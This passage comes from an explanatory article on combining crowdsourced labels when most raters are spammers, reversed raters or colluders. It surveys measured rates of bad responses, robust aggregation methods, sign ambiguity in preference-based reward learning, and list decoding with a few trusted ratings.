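# Crowdsourced labeling when most raters are unreliable or adversarial

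## What crowdsourced labeling is and how raters go wrong

Crowdsourced labeling means asking many people, usually strangers recruited online, to judge a large set of items, and combining their judgments into one answer per item. The items may be photographs to tag, student essays to grade or pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Companies and researchers use crowds because they are cheaper and faster than a panel of experts, and because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, so if seven people out of ten think a photograph shows a dog, it probably does.

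Whether the raters' errors cancel depends on who the ten people are. Some raters click at random to get paid sooner, and some have a reason to lie. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives the examples of peer grading in online courses, where students can collude to inflate their marks, and review sites, where firms post praise for their own products and complaints about their rivals'. When such raters are few, everyone else outvotes them, but the problem becomes hard when they are the majority.

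### The rating matrix

The answers go into a rating matrix, a table with one row per rater and one column per item. The matrix below adapts an illustration from Steinhardt and colleagues, with some numbers changed and one rater added. Six items have a true quality between 0.1 and 1.0, and each of six raters scores three of them. A number in parentheses is the score a rater would have given if asked, which nobody sees.

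| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reliable rater 1 | 0.9 | (0.8) | 0.7 | (0.6) | (0.5) | 0.4 |
| Reliable rater 2 | (1.0) | 0.9 | (0.8) | 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.0) |
| Spammer | 1.0 | 0.0 | (1.0) | (0.0) | 1.0 | (0.0) |
| Reversed rater | (0.0) | (0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 | (0.8) | 0.9 |
| Colluder 1 | 1.0 | (0.8) | (0.6) | 0.0 | (0.0) | 1.0 |
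| Colluder 2 | (1.0) | 0.8 | (0.6) | (0.0) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Averaging the visible scores correctly ranks item A first, at 0.97, but ranks item F, the worst of the six, second, at 0.83. The two colluders had agreed to push F, and the reversed rater, who scores everything backwards, accidentally helped them. Only one reliable rater scored F. The colluders are also hard to spot because their scores for the good items are perfectly accurate.

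Real matrices are much emptier than this one, because a crowd splits up work that no single person could finish. Suppose 1,000 raters each score 30 items out of 10,000. They fill 30,000 of 10 million cells, or 0.3%, and each item gets three scores on average. Two given raters have 0.09 items in common on average (30 × 30 / 10,000), so more than nine pairs in ten have none. The two reliable raters in the small table also share no item, so comparing their scores directly can't show that they agree. Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager assign items at random and limit how many raters score each one, because colluders who could choose their items would all rate the same few.

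### Kinds of rater

In the simplest version of the definition, a reliable rater's scores match the manager's own judgment on average, and the rater's errors are independent of everybody else's. Even a rater who gets a yes/no question right only three times in five can qualify. In the more general version, harsh and lenient raters both count as reliable if they would rank the items in roughly the same order as the manager. The share of raters who are reliable is called the reliable fraction, written α (alpha). In the small table it is one third.

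A spammer gives each answer with the same probability whatever the item is, so the answers carry no information about the items. For example, a spammer might toss a coin for each item or always press the first button.

A consistently reversed rater knows the right answer and gives the opposite, out of malice or because they misread the scale. On a yes/no question, someone who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time, provided the manager knows to flip the answers. Reversed answers are less informative when there are more options. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, use a statistical model that separates a worker's skill from their intention. Their "simple" adversary works out the right answer and then picks at random among the others, so a skilled adversary's answer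 to a five-option question rules out only one option. Their "crafty" adversary answers easy questions correctly and lies only on harder ones within their ability, which lets them build up a good record first. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis define both kinds but ran experiments only on the simple one.

An adversarial rater in the strict sense may do anything, including coordinating with other raters and learning how the manager will combine the answers. Steinhardt and colleagues assume this worst case for every unreliable rater. The assumption also covers spammers and reversed raters, since an adversary may answer at random or backwards.

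One person can produce the effect of collusion by operating many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. Alpha is a share of accounts, so twenty honest people with one account each and one person with eighty accounts make a crowd with an alpha of 0.2. Reputation scores are a weak defence because, as Kurve and colleagues note, they are vulnerable to Sybil attacks and to "whitewashing", in which a rater with a bad record abandons the account and opens a new one.

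### Ten votes on one question

Suppose ten people answer a yes/no question, and two of them are reliable raters who are each right 90% of the time. Those two cast 1.8 correct votes on average. The number of correct votes from the other eight depends on how they are bad.

| What the other eight do | Right votes out of ten, on average |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 5.8 |
| Always answer yes | 9.8 if the truth is yes, 1.8 if it is no |
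| Answer independently, wrong 90% of the time | 2.6 |
| Agree on the wrong answer | 1.8 |

When the other eight raters toss coins, the two reliable people still make the majority more likely to be right than wrong. A majority vote of ten, with ties broken at random, is right on about 70% of questions, and a vote of a hundred in the same proportions is right on about 96%. Adding voters in these proportions doesn't help against colluders, because at most a fifth of the votes can be right however many people vote.

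The second row shows that laziness is not always harmless noise. Eight people all press the first button without coordinating, yet on every question where the true answer is no, the tally looks the same as if they had conspired to answer wrongly. Knowing alpha is therefore not enough to predict how badly a vote will go.

### Measured rates of bad responses

Most measurements come from psychologists who recruit survey participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where people do small online tasks for small payments. The most quoted figure, which is also among the worst, comes from *Too Good to Be True* (Webb and Tangney, 2022). They judged 14 of 529 responses to a long mental-health questionnaire valid, or 2.6%, after screening for eligibility, understanding of the consent form, attention, speed and finally whether the written answers made sense.

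That percentage should not be generalized to MTurk as a whole, and Webb and Tangney did not claim that it should be. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, objected that 193 of the 529 were ineligible, another 136 failed the consent quiz and so never took part, and 44 more quit midway. The 14 are 9% of the remaining 156. They also thought the survey was much too long, at up to 50 minutes when they recommend 5 to 15, and poorly paid, at about $6 by their estimate. A second reply, *Too Anecdotal to Be True*, also blamed choices in the study's design. The objections are fair, but 9% is still a very low yield, and some commercial labeling tasks are also long, tedious and badly paid.

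Larger samples give a less extreme picture. Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, ran three MTurk surveys between 2018 and 2020 and considered 25 to 35% of the data dubious, though they found no sign of the "bot epidemic" that other researchers had feared. CloudResearch, a company that helps academics run studies on MTurk, vetted about 165,000 workers and blocked about 65,000 (39%) for low quality. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, tested that vetting in a preregistered study of 300 workers the company had approved, 300 it had blocked and 300 recruited with the usual MTurk filters. Of those recruited with the usual filters, 72% passed all four attention checks and only about 60% correctly described three very simple pictures. The blocked group performed at chance on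 several measures. Participants said they would pay as much as $780,000 for a soda. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which has an interest in making unvetted workers look bad, but the data are public.

A newer audit, *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025), found worse results. It recruited 1,331 American MTurk workers between May and September 2024, across a main experiment and a replication, and hid five check questions in a short questionnaire. Nearly everyone could subtract 12 from 17, but only about 40% of ordinary workers also agreed that a marathon runner is likely to be tired and that a student who failed an important exam is likely to be upset. Fewer than 20% got all five checks right. The last check asked whether a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad, and only the strongest possible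 disagreement counted as correct, so some careful people who dislike extreme answers may have failed it. A dislike of extremes is less likely to explain a second result. The questionnaire asked every question twice in different words, and in the main experiment the correlation between a worker's two sets of answers averaged 0.11 among workers recruited without any filter. Among "Masters", whom Amazon selects for past performance, the correlation was above 0.7, and at least 90% passed all the checks.

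In the same audit, workers whose past employers had approved at least 95% of their tasks did no better than workers admitted with no filter, although requiring that approval rate is the standard remedy. Hauser and colleagues explain that researchers who recruit through CloudResearch had rejected just 0.5% of some 40 million submissions, partly because ethics boards often insist on paying everybody. Almost every account, good or bad, therefore has an excellent record.

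Reported rates of unreliable responses vary widely. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* cites a study that classed 94.5% of 271 responses as fraudulent and the remaining 5.5% as suspicious. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* compared platforms using a lenient rule that required participants to pass two of three checks. It kept nearly everyone from MTurk and from Prolific, a platform built for academic studies, but excluded a fifth to a quarter of the participants from two other sources.

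None of these percentages can be read as one minus alpha. The studies measured survey-takers, mostly American, and answering a survey about boredom or mobile phones is a different job from labeling. Attention checks detect people who are not reading, so an adversary who reads carefully passes them all. The percentages also count people rather than ratings, and in an open-ended labeling job a spammer who works ten times as fast can submit ten times as many ratings. There is probably a realistic chance that only a minority of raters are reliable when a project recruits from an open platform with weak filters, and a much smaller chance after serious vetting.

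### Spam at data-labeling vendors

AI companies mostly buy their ratings through vendors, who recruit and supervise the raters, and the evidence about this work comes from journalists. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine into Scale AI, a vendor that worked for Google at the time. According to internal documents, contributors to a program meant for subject experts submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager recalled the company assigning 800 spammers to one team, where they filled every task with junk. Some contributors the company caught came back through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, which is an example of whitewashing. Scale AI disputed the story and told Inc. that it removed spam before anything reached customers.

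Vendors can also misjudge their raters. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale AI left spreadsheets open to the public that labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and other files named people the company had "mistakenly banned".

In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors on OpenAI projects say that colleagues were fired for secretly letting a language model do their work. Some of these projects involve more than ten thousand people. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches.

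Both investigations rely on a few insiders, most of them anonymous, and neither gives a rate of bad ratings. Nobody outside the companies knows how many got through. The investigations do establish that the kinds of rater defined above exist in this trade, and that one person can be more than one kind. Another contractor, who had rated for several AI companies, told Cox of sometimes paying no attention and choosing at random, and sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. The contractor was not sure it made much difference, with hundreds of other people rating too. That is reasonable if most of those hundreds are reliable, but it doesn't tell us what anyone can recover from the ratings if alpha is below one half.

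## Why agreement among raters fails when reliable raters are a minority

Methods that combine crowd ratings usually have no correct answers to check against, so they score raters by how well they agree with one another. The reasoning is that people who know the answer will tend to agree, while the answers of people who don't will scatter. Every such method relies on an assumption about the average rater or the majority, which may be false when reliable raters are a minority. The method can then return wrong answers with high confidence.

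### Inferring reliability from agreement

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. Suppose each rater independently answers yes/no questions correctly with some probability p, and let μ be the average of 2p − 1 over the crowd. μ is 1 if everyone is always right, 0 if everyone guesses at random and −1 if everyone is always wrong. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) prove in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that when ℓ raters answer each question, a majority vote is wrong with an average probability of at most e^(−ℓμ²/4). This bound requires a positive μ, meaning that the average rater does better than chance. If μ is negative, extra ratings make the majority more likely to be wrong. The earlier crowd of ten, with two reliable raters and eight who are independently wrong 90% of the time, has μ = −0.48.

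Sports judging drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies this rule for yes/no reports when k of the n raters are adversaries who can see everyone else's reports. Dropping the k highest and k lowest reports and averaging the rest is the best possible rule for one common measure of error, but only while the adversaries' share is below a certain bound. The extra error adversaries can cause grows roughly as γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is their share. This expression equals 0.125 when γ is 10%, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%. It has no finite value at 50%, where the rule would drop every report.

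Neither rule learns anything about individual raters. Dawid and Skene proposed a way of doing so in 1979, for a problem in which several clinicians had classified the same patients. A simple version has three steps:

1. Take a provisional answer for each item, often the majority's.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of items on which the rater matches the provisional answers.
3. Work out new provisional answers by a weighted vote, in which a rater with estimated accuracy p has weight ln(p/(1 − p)), and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

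A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2, one with 60% gets 0.4 and a coin-tosser gets 0. A rater who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so their answer counts as a vote for the opposite answer. The full version uses probabilities instead of definite answers and gives each rater a separate accuracy for each true answer, which accounts for raters who lean towards yes.

Weighting raters by their past agreement with the consensus helps when most of them are reliable. *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) simulated a crowd of mostly ordinary raters, who were right about 60% of the time, with some experts and adversaries. Plain majority voting got 71% of the answers right, and weighting by past agreement raised that to 78%.

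If eight of the ten raters instead collude on the same wrong answers, the majority is wrong on every item, and step 2 scores those eight as 100% accurate. The two reliable raters match the majority only when they make a mistake, so step 2 scores them as 10% accurate. In step 3 they receive negative weights, so the vote counts their correct answers as evidence for the wrong ones, and further rounds give the same result.

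Karger and colleagues use a related method with stronger guarantees. It codes yes as +1 and no as −1. An item's score is the sum of its answers, each multiplied by the weight of the rater who gave it. A rater's weight is the sum of that rater's answers, each multiplied by the item's score. The method alternates between computing scores and weights. When it computes the weight for a rater's answer to an item, it leaves that item out so that the answer doesn't affect its own weight. The number of ratings needed per item is proportional to 1/q, where q is the average of (2p − 1)² across raters and p is a rater's probability of answering correctly. A majority vote can need a number proportional to 1/q². No method can improve on 1/q by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

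The method begins with random weights that are positive on average, and the proof requires the average rater to be right more than half the time. Karger and colleagues explain why this requirement is necessary. If every true answer were reversed, and every rater who is right with probability p were instead right with probability 1 − p, the crowd would produce exactly the same ratings. The crowd with eight liars has a q of 0.64, the same as a crowd in which all ten people are right 90% of the time. Its ratings are therefore very informative, but no one can tell from them which of two opposite sets of answers is correct. A manager who knew from some other source that μ was negative could run the method and reverse the output.

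They also suggest that one could define the truth as whatever most of the crowd agrees on. They asked MTurk workers which of two colours a third looks more like, and the definition works for that question. It doesn't work for whether a student's proof is valid, or for anything raters have a motive to lie about.

Average accuracy can be above one half even when α is below it. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 items, 30% of raters were always right and the rest tossed coins. Average accuracy was 65%, and the method beat majority voting once each item had at least five ratings.

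### The rank-one model and corrupted raters

The guarantees above assume that raters make mistakes independently, which colluders don't. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) assumes that most raters fit the simple model, in which each rater has one fixed accuracy, and places no restrictions on the others.

For yes/no items, a rater's skill can be defined as 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the rater is right. Two raters who are right 90% and 80% of the time have skills of 0.8 and 0.6 and should agree on 74% of the items they share. If we rescale agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, their rate becomes 0.48, which is 0.8 × 0.6. So in a table of rescaled agreement rates, with raters as both rows and columns, every cell is the product of two skills. Such a table is called a rank-one matrix, and its missing cells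 can be filled in from a fairly small number of known ones.

A corrupted rater can put arbitrary numbers in one row and one column of the agreement matrix. To estimate a rater's skill, Ma and Olshevsky's method divides the rater's agreement with each colleague by that colleague's estimated skill. It then drops the F highest and F lowest results, averages the rest, and repeats the process for everyone. F is the largest number of corrupted colleagues that any rater may have. When the manager picks at random which raters share items, the method provably tolerates a corrupted share of about 1/(2 ln ln n) in a crowd of n. This share shrinks so slowly that it is still 16% for ten billion raters, but that is far below half, and no fixed share stays within this bound as the crowd grows indefinitely.

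The method performed better in tests than its proof guarantees. In the standard simulated crowd, 20 of 80 raters were adversaries, in five groups whose members gave identical answers and were right 30% of the time. Each adversary answered about 40% of the 1,600 items and each ordinary rater about 4%, so a typical item had eight adversarial answers and between two and three ordinary ones. In most of these tests, twelve established methods got more than 60% of the answers wrong, while the new one got less than 20% wrong. The new method compares raters with one another, so adversaries gain little by submitting many ratings. It assigned them negative skills because they disagreed with most of the ordinary raters. It coped with up to 28 adversaries out of 80 raters. When every adversary acted alone, at least one other method also kept its errors below 20%, so much of the damage to the older methods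 came from collusion.

Ma and Olshevsky also took 17 public datasets and replaced randomly chosen raters with adversaries. Their method did best on 16, and on the larger datasets it was the only method that could handle about half the raters being corrupted. They explain that the ordinary raters in the other dataset did not appear reliable in the first place. Since the adversaries were artificial, the tests don't show how many corrupted raters real crowds contain.

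The model has the same ambiguity that Karger and colleagues found. The product of two skills stays the same if both change sign, so the agreement table can't distinguish a crowd from one in which every rater's skill has the opposite sign. Ma and Olshevsky's method recovers only the size of each skill, and a separate step assigns the signs.

### The permuted-copies argument

Steinhardt and colleagues give a short argument that every method needs an assumption of this kind. Suppose the reliable raters are a minority, and an equally large group of adversaries all use the same shuffle of the items. Each adversary gives each item the score that a reliable rater would give to the item shuffled into its place. The table below shows two such shuffles of the six items from the earlier example.

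| Average scores | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Camp 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Camp 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Only someone who knows the true qualities can tell that Camp 1 is the reliable one. The rows contain the same six numbers, and if the adversaries also copy the size of the reliable raters' errors, raters agree equally well within every camp. Averaging all three camps ranks item E first, although it is the second worst.

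The argument has four premises:

1. Reliable raters are no more than half of the crowd, so the other raters can form at least one camp of the same size. In general there is room for 1/α camps, which is five if α is 0.2.
2. The members of each false camp answer from a shared false key.
3. The false keys look as plausible as the truth, and the false camps make the same sort of errors as the reliable raters.
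4. The manager knows nothing about the items except the ratings.

If all four hold and the adversaries choose their shuffles at random, each camp is equally likely to be the reliable one, whatever the ratings are. Any rule for picking a camp is then right with probability at most α, or one in five if α is 0.2. Collecting more ratings makes the camps easier to detect but doesn't help identify the reliable one. This argument fails when more than half the raters are reliable. If 60% are reliable, any other group containing 60% of the crowd must include at least a third of the reliable raters, so the adversaries cannot form a false camp of that size.

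Picking the largest group of raters who agree can also fail, because adversaries who make up 80% of the crowd could form a single group four times the size of the reliable one.

### What if the adversaries are lazy, uncoordinated or ignorant?

Some crowds with an α below one half don't meet all the premises, and agreement can still work for them.

Two reliable raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes/no items, while a lazy rater who answers at random agrees with anyone on about 50%. With enough shared items, a reliable group of 30% or even 10% therefore stands out as the only one whose members agree more often than chance, which is why the method of Karger and colleagues succeeded in the simulation with 30% reliable raters. Agreement is misleading when lazy raters all press the first button, because they agree with each other on every item. Dawid and Skene's full model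 can handle these raters in principle, because someone who always says yes does so whether or not yes is correct, so the model can learn that the answer gives no evidence about the item. But if such raters are the majority and the fit starts from the majority's answers, it starts with every item labeled yes and has no examples of items labeled no to learn from.

Lack of coordination among unreliable raters helps the manager when a question has several wrong answers. With five options, two reliable raters still agree about 81% of the time, but two liars who each pick a wrong option at random agree only 25% of the time. Colluding groups that work against each other, such as rival firms that each praise their own products, also help. If 30% of raters are reliable and the rest belong to seven unconnected groups of 10%, the reliable raters are the largest group without being a majority. Yes/no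 questions and comparisons between two items lack this protection because they have only one wrong answer, so raters who lie independently still agree with each other.

Adversaries can imitate reliable raters without seeing their answers or even knowing which items are good. They can make up an answer key with about the right proportion of good and bad items, and follow it with occasional mistakes. If they guess the error rate wrongly, the manager will see camps with different error rates, but would still need to know which rate is normal for honest people.

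The remaining premise, that the manager knows nothing about the items, is the easiest to change. The manager can rate a few items personally or use gold questions, whose answers are already known. Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that only the manager's own ratings can break the tie.

A deliberate attack with several well-made false answer keys is probably rare, although one person with many accounts could carry it out. Raters are more likely to form camps by accident. For example, raters who secretly paste in answers from the same chatbot would agree with one another, including on its mistakes.

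### Reward and trust are fixed only up to a sign

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies the two-camp version of the problem in preference-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task, such as making a simulated robot walk, from people's judgments about which of two attempts was better. The program first fits a reward model, a function R that scores each attempt, and then trains the robot to get high scores.

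TriTrust-PBRL learns a function R that scores attempts and, at the same time, a signed trust value t for each rater. The probability that a rater prefers attempt x to attempt y is σ(t × (R(x) − R(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If x scores two points more than y, a rater with a trust of 1 prefers x 88% of the time, a rater with a trust of 0 prefers it 50% of the time, and a rater with a trust of −1 prefers it 12% of the time. During training, trust rises for raters who agree with the current R, drifts towards zero for those who answer at random, and becomes negative for those who consistently disagree. The program reverses the judgments of raters with negative trust and learns from the reversed judgments.

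#### The proof

The predicted probabilities depend only on the product of a rater's trust value and a difference in reward. Suppose two solutions predict the same probabilities for every comparison. Because σ always increases, the products must also match, so across the pairs any one rater judged, the reward differences in the second solution are a fixed multiple of those in the first. If two raters judged the same pair of attempts, and the attempts differ in reward, the raters' multiples must be equal. When a chain of such shared pairs links all the raters, they all have the same multiple, a. When a chain of comparisons also links all the attempts, the second solution's rewards must be aR + b and its trust values t/a, where R and t are the rewards and trust values in the first.

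The constant b has no effect, since only differences between scores matter. TriTrust-PBRL also rescales trust so that its largest absolute value is 1, which leaves only a = 1 and a = −1. When a = −1, the scores are reversed, and liars and reliable raters swap roles. Both solutions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Karger and colleagues described the same mirror-image ambiguity, but here a robot trained on the wrong solution will learn to do the task as badly as possible.

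The proof requires raters to share some pairs. In the experiments, each rater judged a separate set of pairs, as often happens in crowdsourcing, and only the common reward model connected the raters. Hosseini and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover this case. The ambiguity could in principle be worse there, because only the form of the reward model prevents each rater's part of the data from flipping independently.

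#### The synthetic tests

To see which solution the program picks, Hosseini and colleagues made up 500 attempts with a known true reward and divided them among four artificial raters, who each compared 256 pairs. Reliable raters followed the true reward with some noise, noisy raters chose at random, and adversarial raters followed the reverse of the true reward. A run counted as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

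They compared two ways of starting. The "stabilised" version starts with zero reward for everything and equal trust in every rater, so the first step is an ordinary fit to all the ratings, and the larger group of raters determines its direction. Those raters then gain trust, which reinforces that direction. The "standard" version starts with large random rewards. Each figure below is the share of 200 runs that found the right direction.

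| Raters | Standard start | Stabilised start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

In the second row, the stabilised program gave the reliable raters an average trust of 0.84 and the adversary −0.84, as intended. In the third row, it trusted the adversary and distrusted the reliable raters.

With ten raters, Hosseini and colleagues tried all 66 possible mixtures of the three types. The stabilised version was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, was close to chance when the numbers were equal, and picked the reversed reward when adversaries outnumbered reliable raters. Noisy raters made little difference, although a large number of them could make the result less clear near a tie. α therefore does not have to exceed one half. A group of two reliable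 raters, one adversary and seven noisy raters meets the requirement with an α of 0.2, which is consistent with the effect of lazy raters in general.

Ratings from one reliable and three reversed raters are statistically identical to ratings from three reliable and one reversed rater when the true reward is the opposite one. The last two rows of the table are therefore the same problem for the standard start. It found the minority's direction in 62.5% of runs in the last row and failed to find the majority's direction in 64% of runs in the row above, so the 62.5% isn't partial success with a reliable minority. A manager who used the standard start because it sometimes finds a reliable minority's direction would be wrong about two times in three when the reliable raters are a majority, and couldn't tell from the ratings which case applied.

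Hosseini and colleagues attribute the standard version's behaviour to its random starting reward, which points in an arbitrary direction before the program has used any ratings. The program then trusts whichever raters happen to agree with that direction. This explains why the majority doesn't always win, but not why the minority wins more than half the time, since an arbitrary direction should give about 50%. The minority's extra wins probably come from the size of the first updates. Compared with a large random reward, all raters seem to be answering at random, so the program lowers its trust in all of them. Trust starts at only 0.01, so one step can make it negative for every rater, and the program then learns the reverse of what most of them say. The results for even larger starting rewards fit this explanation, as the minority's direction won 81.5% of the time with one reliable and three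 adversarial raters, and the program was never right with three reliable raters and one noisy one.

#### Weaker adversaries and simulated robots

The stabilised version was also right in every run when the one adversary among the four raters was weaker or lied only some of the time. It gave a small negative trust value to an adversary who lied weakly but consistently. An adversary who reversed a quarter or half of the answers got a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so the program mostly ignored that rater.

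The gains carried over to simulated robots, in tests where reliable raters always outnumbered adversarial ones. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, with one adversary among four raters, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, an older method that treats all raters alike, stayed near zero. On a walking task with only 500 comparisons, two reliable and three noisy raters produced a score of 263, and replacing one noisy rater with an adversary raised it to 533. A consistent adversary can therefore be more useful than a noisy rater, though the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

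All the adversaries in these tests reversed their answers. A single trust number can't describe a group that shares a shuffled answer key, because the group's answers have little correlation, positive or negative, with the true reward. If such a group outnumbered the reliable raters, the program would probably learn the group's reward and treat the reliable raters as noise.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest fixing the direction with an "external anchor", meaning information that doesn't come from the raters. If there are only two opposite rewards to choose between, five trusted comparisons, each right 90% of the time, would pick the correct one about 99% of the time. Shuffled keys produce more than two candidates, and the manager has to find them with list decoding before any anchor can help.

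## A short list of candidate answers and a few trusted ratings

A manager who can't tell which camp of raters is reliable can still list each camp's answers. One set of answers on the list will be right or nearly right, and the manager can use a few trusted ratings to identify it. Producing the list is called list decoding, and combining a large untrusted dataset with a small trusted one is called semi-verified learning.

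### List decoding

The idea comes from coding theory, the study of how to send messages over unreliable channels. Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020), in *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, trace it to Elias in 1957 and Wozencraft in 1958. Suppose a sender has four possible messages and encodes them as 000000, 111000, 000111 and 111111. Any two of these differ in at least three places, so the receiver can still identify the message if noise flips one digit. If noise can flip up to two digits and 110000 arrives, the sender could have sent 111000 (one flip) or 000000 (two flips). A list decoder returns both, and the receiver may have other information that rules one of them out.

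Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought the idea into machine learning with *Clustering via Similarity Functions*, work first published in 2008. They wanted to group items by similarity. Suppose a collection has documents on tennis, soccer, theoretical computer science and AI. Two documents on the same topic have a similarity of 1, documents on the two sports or on the two computing topics have a similarity of ½, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A user who asks for three groups might want the sports merged or the computing topics merged. The similarities give no reason to prefer either, so the program can return both groupings.

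Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, extended list decoding to datasets in which most of the data may be adversarial. They call a problem (m, ε) list decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within error ε of the truth. For a crowd, an answer is a complete set of labels or scores for the items, and ε could be the share of items it gets wrong. The limit m is essential because a list of every possible answer always contains the truth but is useless. For 20 yes/no items, that list would contain 1,048,576 sets of labels.

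### How many camps can exist

If a fraction α = 0.2 of a crowd of 1,000 raters is reliable, there are 200 reliable raters. A camp with fewer than 200 members can't be the whole reliable group, so the manager can ignore it. If no rater belongs to two camps, at most five camps can have 200 or more members, or 1/α in general. The manager doesn't need to know α exactly but must not overestimate it. If the manager assumes 0.2 when α is actually 0.1, the reliable group may be too small to make the list.

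No method can guarantee a shorter list in every case. If the crowd consists of five equal camps, any of them could be the reliable one, by the permuted-copies argument, so the list must include all five.

Counting the camps is harder when they overlap. A rater who scored 30 items out of 10,000 may fit several answer keys, and 1,000 people can form more than 10^200 groups of 200. Most of these groups don't need their own entry on the list, because two groups that share most of their members usually have similar averages. The manager needs a limit on how many members two camps with clearly different answers can share.

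Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, give such a limit for estimating an average. In their setting each data point is a list of numbers, such as one rater's scores for every item. The argument has four steps, shown here for 1,000 raters and an α of 0.2:

1. A camp is a group of at least 200 points around a centre. In any direction, at most 2% of its points (α/10) are further than some distance u from the centre.
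2. Take two camps whose centres are at least 2u apart. Along the line between the centres, every shared member is at least u away from one centre or the other.
3. Only 2% of each camp can be that far out, which is four people per camp if each has 200 members. The two camps therefore share at most eight people.
4. Six such camps would have 1,200 places to fill. The 15 pairs of camps share at most eight people each, so the camps need at least 1,200 − 120 = 1,080 different people, and the crowd has only 1,000.

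At most five camps can therefore have centres that far apart. The general proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues uses a looser limit of 5/α, which is still proportional to 1/α. The argument requires the overlaps between camps to be small. Two groups of 200 picked at random from 1,000 people share 40 members on average, and the crowd contains an enormous number of groups that overlap by about that much, so the argument would give no useful limit if camps with different answers could share 40 members.

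*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) avoids overlaps by collecting only groups that share no members. In the same crowd, each group must have at least 100 raters, and the average of any tenth of a group must be close to the average of the whole group. The manager adds groups until there are no more to find, and ends up with at most ten. Fewer than 100 reliable raters can be left over, because 100 of them would qualify as another group. The collected groups therefore contain at least 100 reliable raters, who must make up at least a tenth of some group. That group's average is close to the average of its reliable members, which is close to the average of all the reliable raters.

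The method is simple, but its guarantee is weak. If removing 5% of the reliable raters can shift their average by one point, the method is only guaranteed to be within 80 points (16/α, with α = 0.2). Searching all possible groups takes exponential time, although the paper gives a faster algorithm for data with bounded variance.

### Shorter lists and more accurate lists

Charikar and colleagues' algorithm lets the manager get a shorter list by accepting a larger error bound. It returns at most 1/((1 − γ)α) candidates, where the manager chooses γ, and its error bound is proportional to 1/√γ. When α is 0.2, a γ of 0.5 allows ten candidates, while a γ of 0.1 allows five but makes the error bound 2.2 times as large. For estimating an average, one candidate is enough when α is at least 0.51.

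Adversaries can make the best candidate inaccurate without forming a separate camp. For example, they can imitate the harshest reliable raters, which makes the reliable camp look larger and harsher than it is. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a short list cannot avoid this kind of error. Even if the reliable data follow a bell curve, no list whose length is a fixed power of 1/α can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log(1/α)) standard deviations.

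A longer list can reduce the error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that a list of about exp(C × log²(1/α)/ε²) candidates, where C is a constant, is enough to achieve an error of ε, and that a much shorter list is not. The length doesn't depend on how many numbers each data point contains. Halving the error multiplies the exponent by four, so a list of ten becomes a list of about 10,000.

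The algorithm is efficient only in a technical sense, because it needs more than e^L data points for a list of length L, or about 5 × 10^21 for a list of 50. The result shows that accurate answers are possible in principle when fewer than half of the raters are reliable, but nobody could run the algorithm on a real crowd with a list that long.

### Choosing from the list with trusted ratings

In the semi-verified model of Charikar and colleagues, the manager has n data points. An unknown αn of them come from the source the manager cares about, and the rest can be anything. The manager also has k points verified to come from that source, where k is much smaller than n. They argue that this matches a common choice in practice between spending the same money on a small accurate dataset or a large doubtful one. In a crowd, the verified points are trusted ratings, such as the manager's own. *Semi-verified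 PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) later applied the model to crowds with an adversarial majority.

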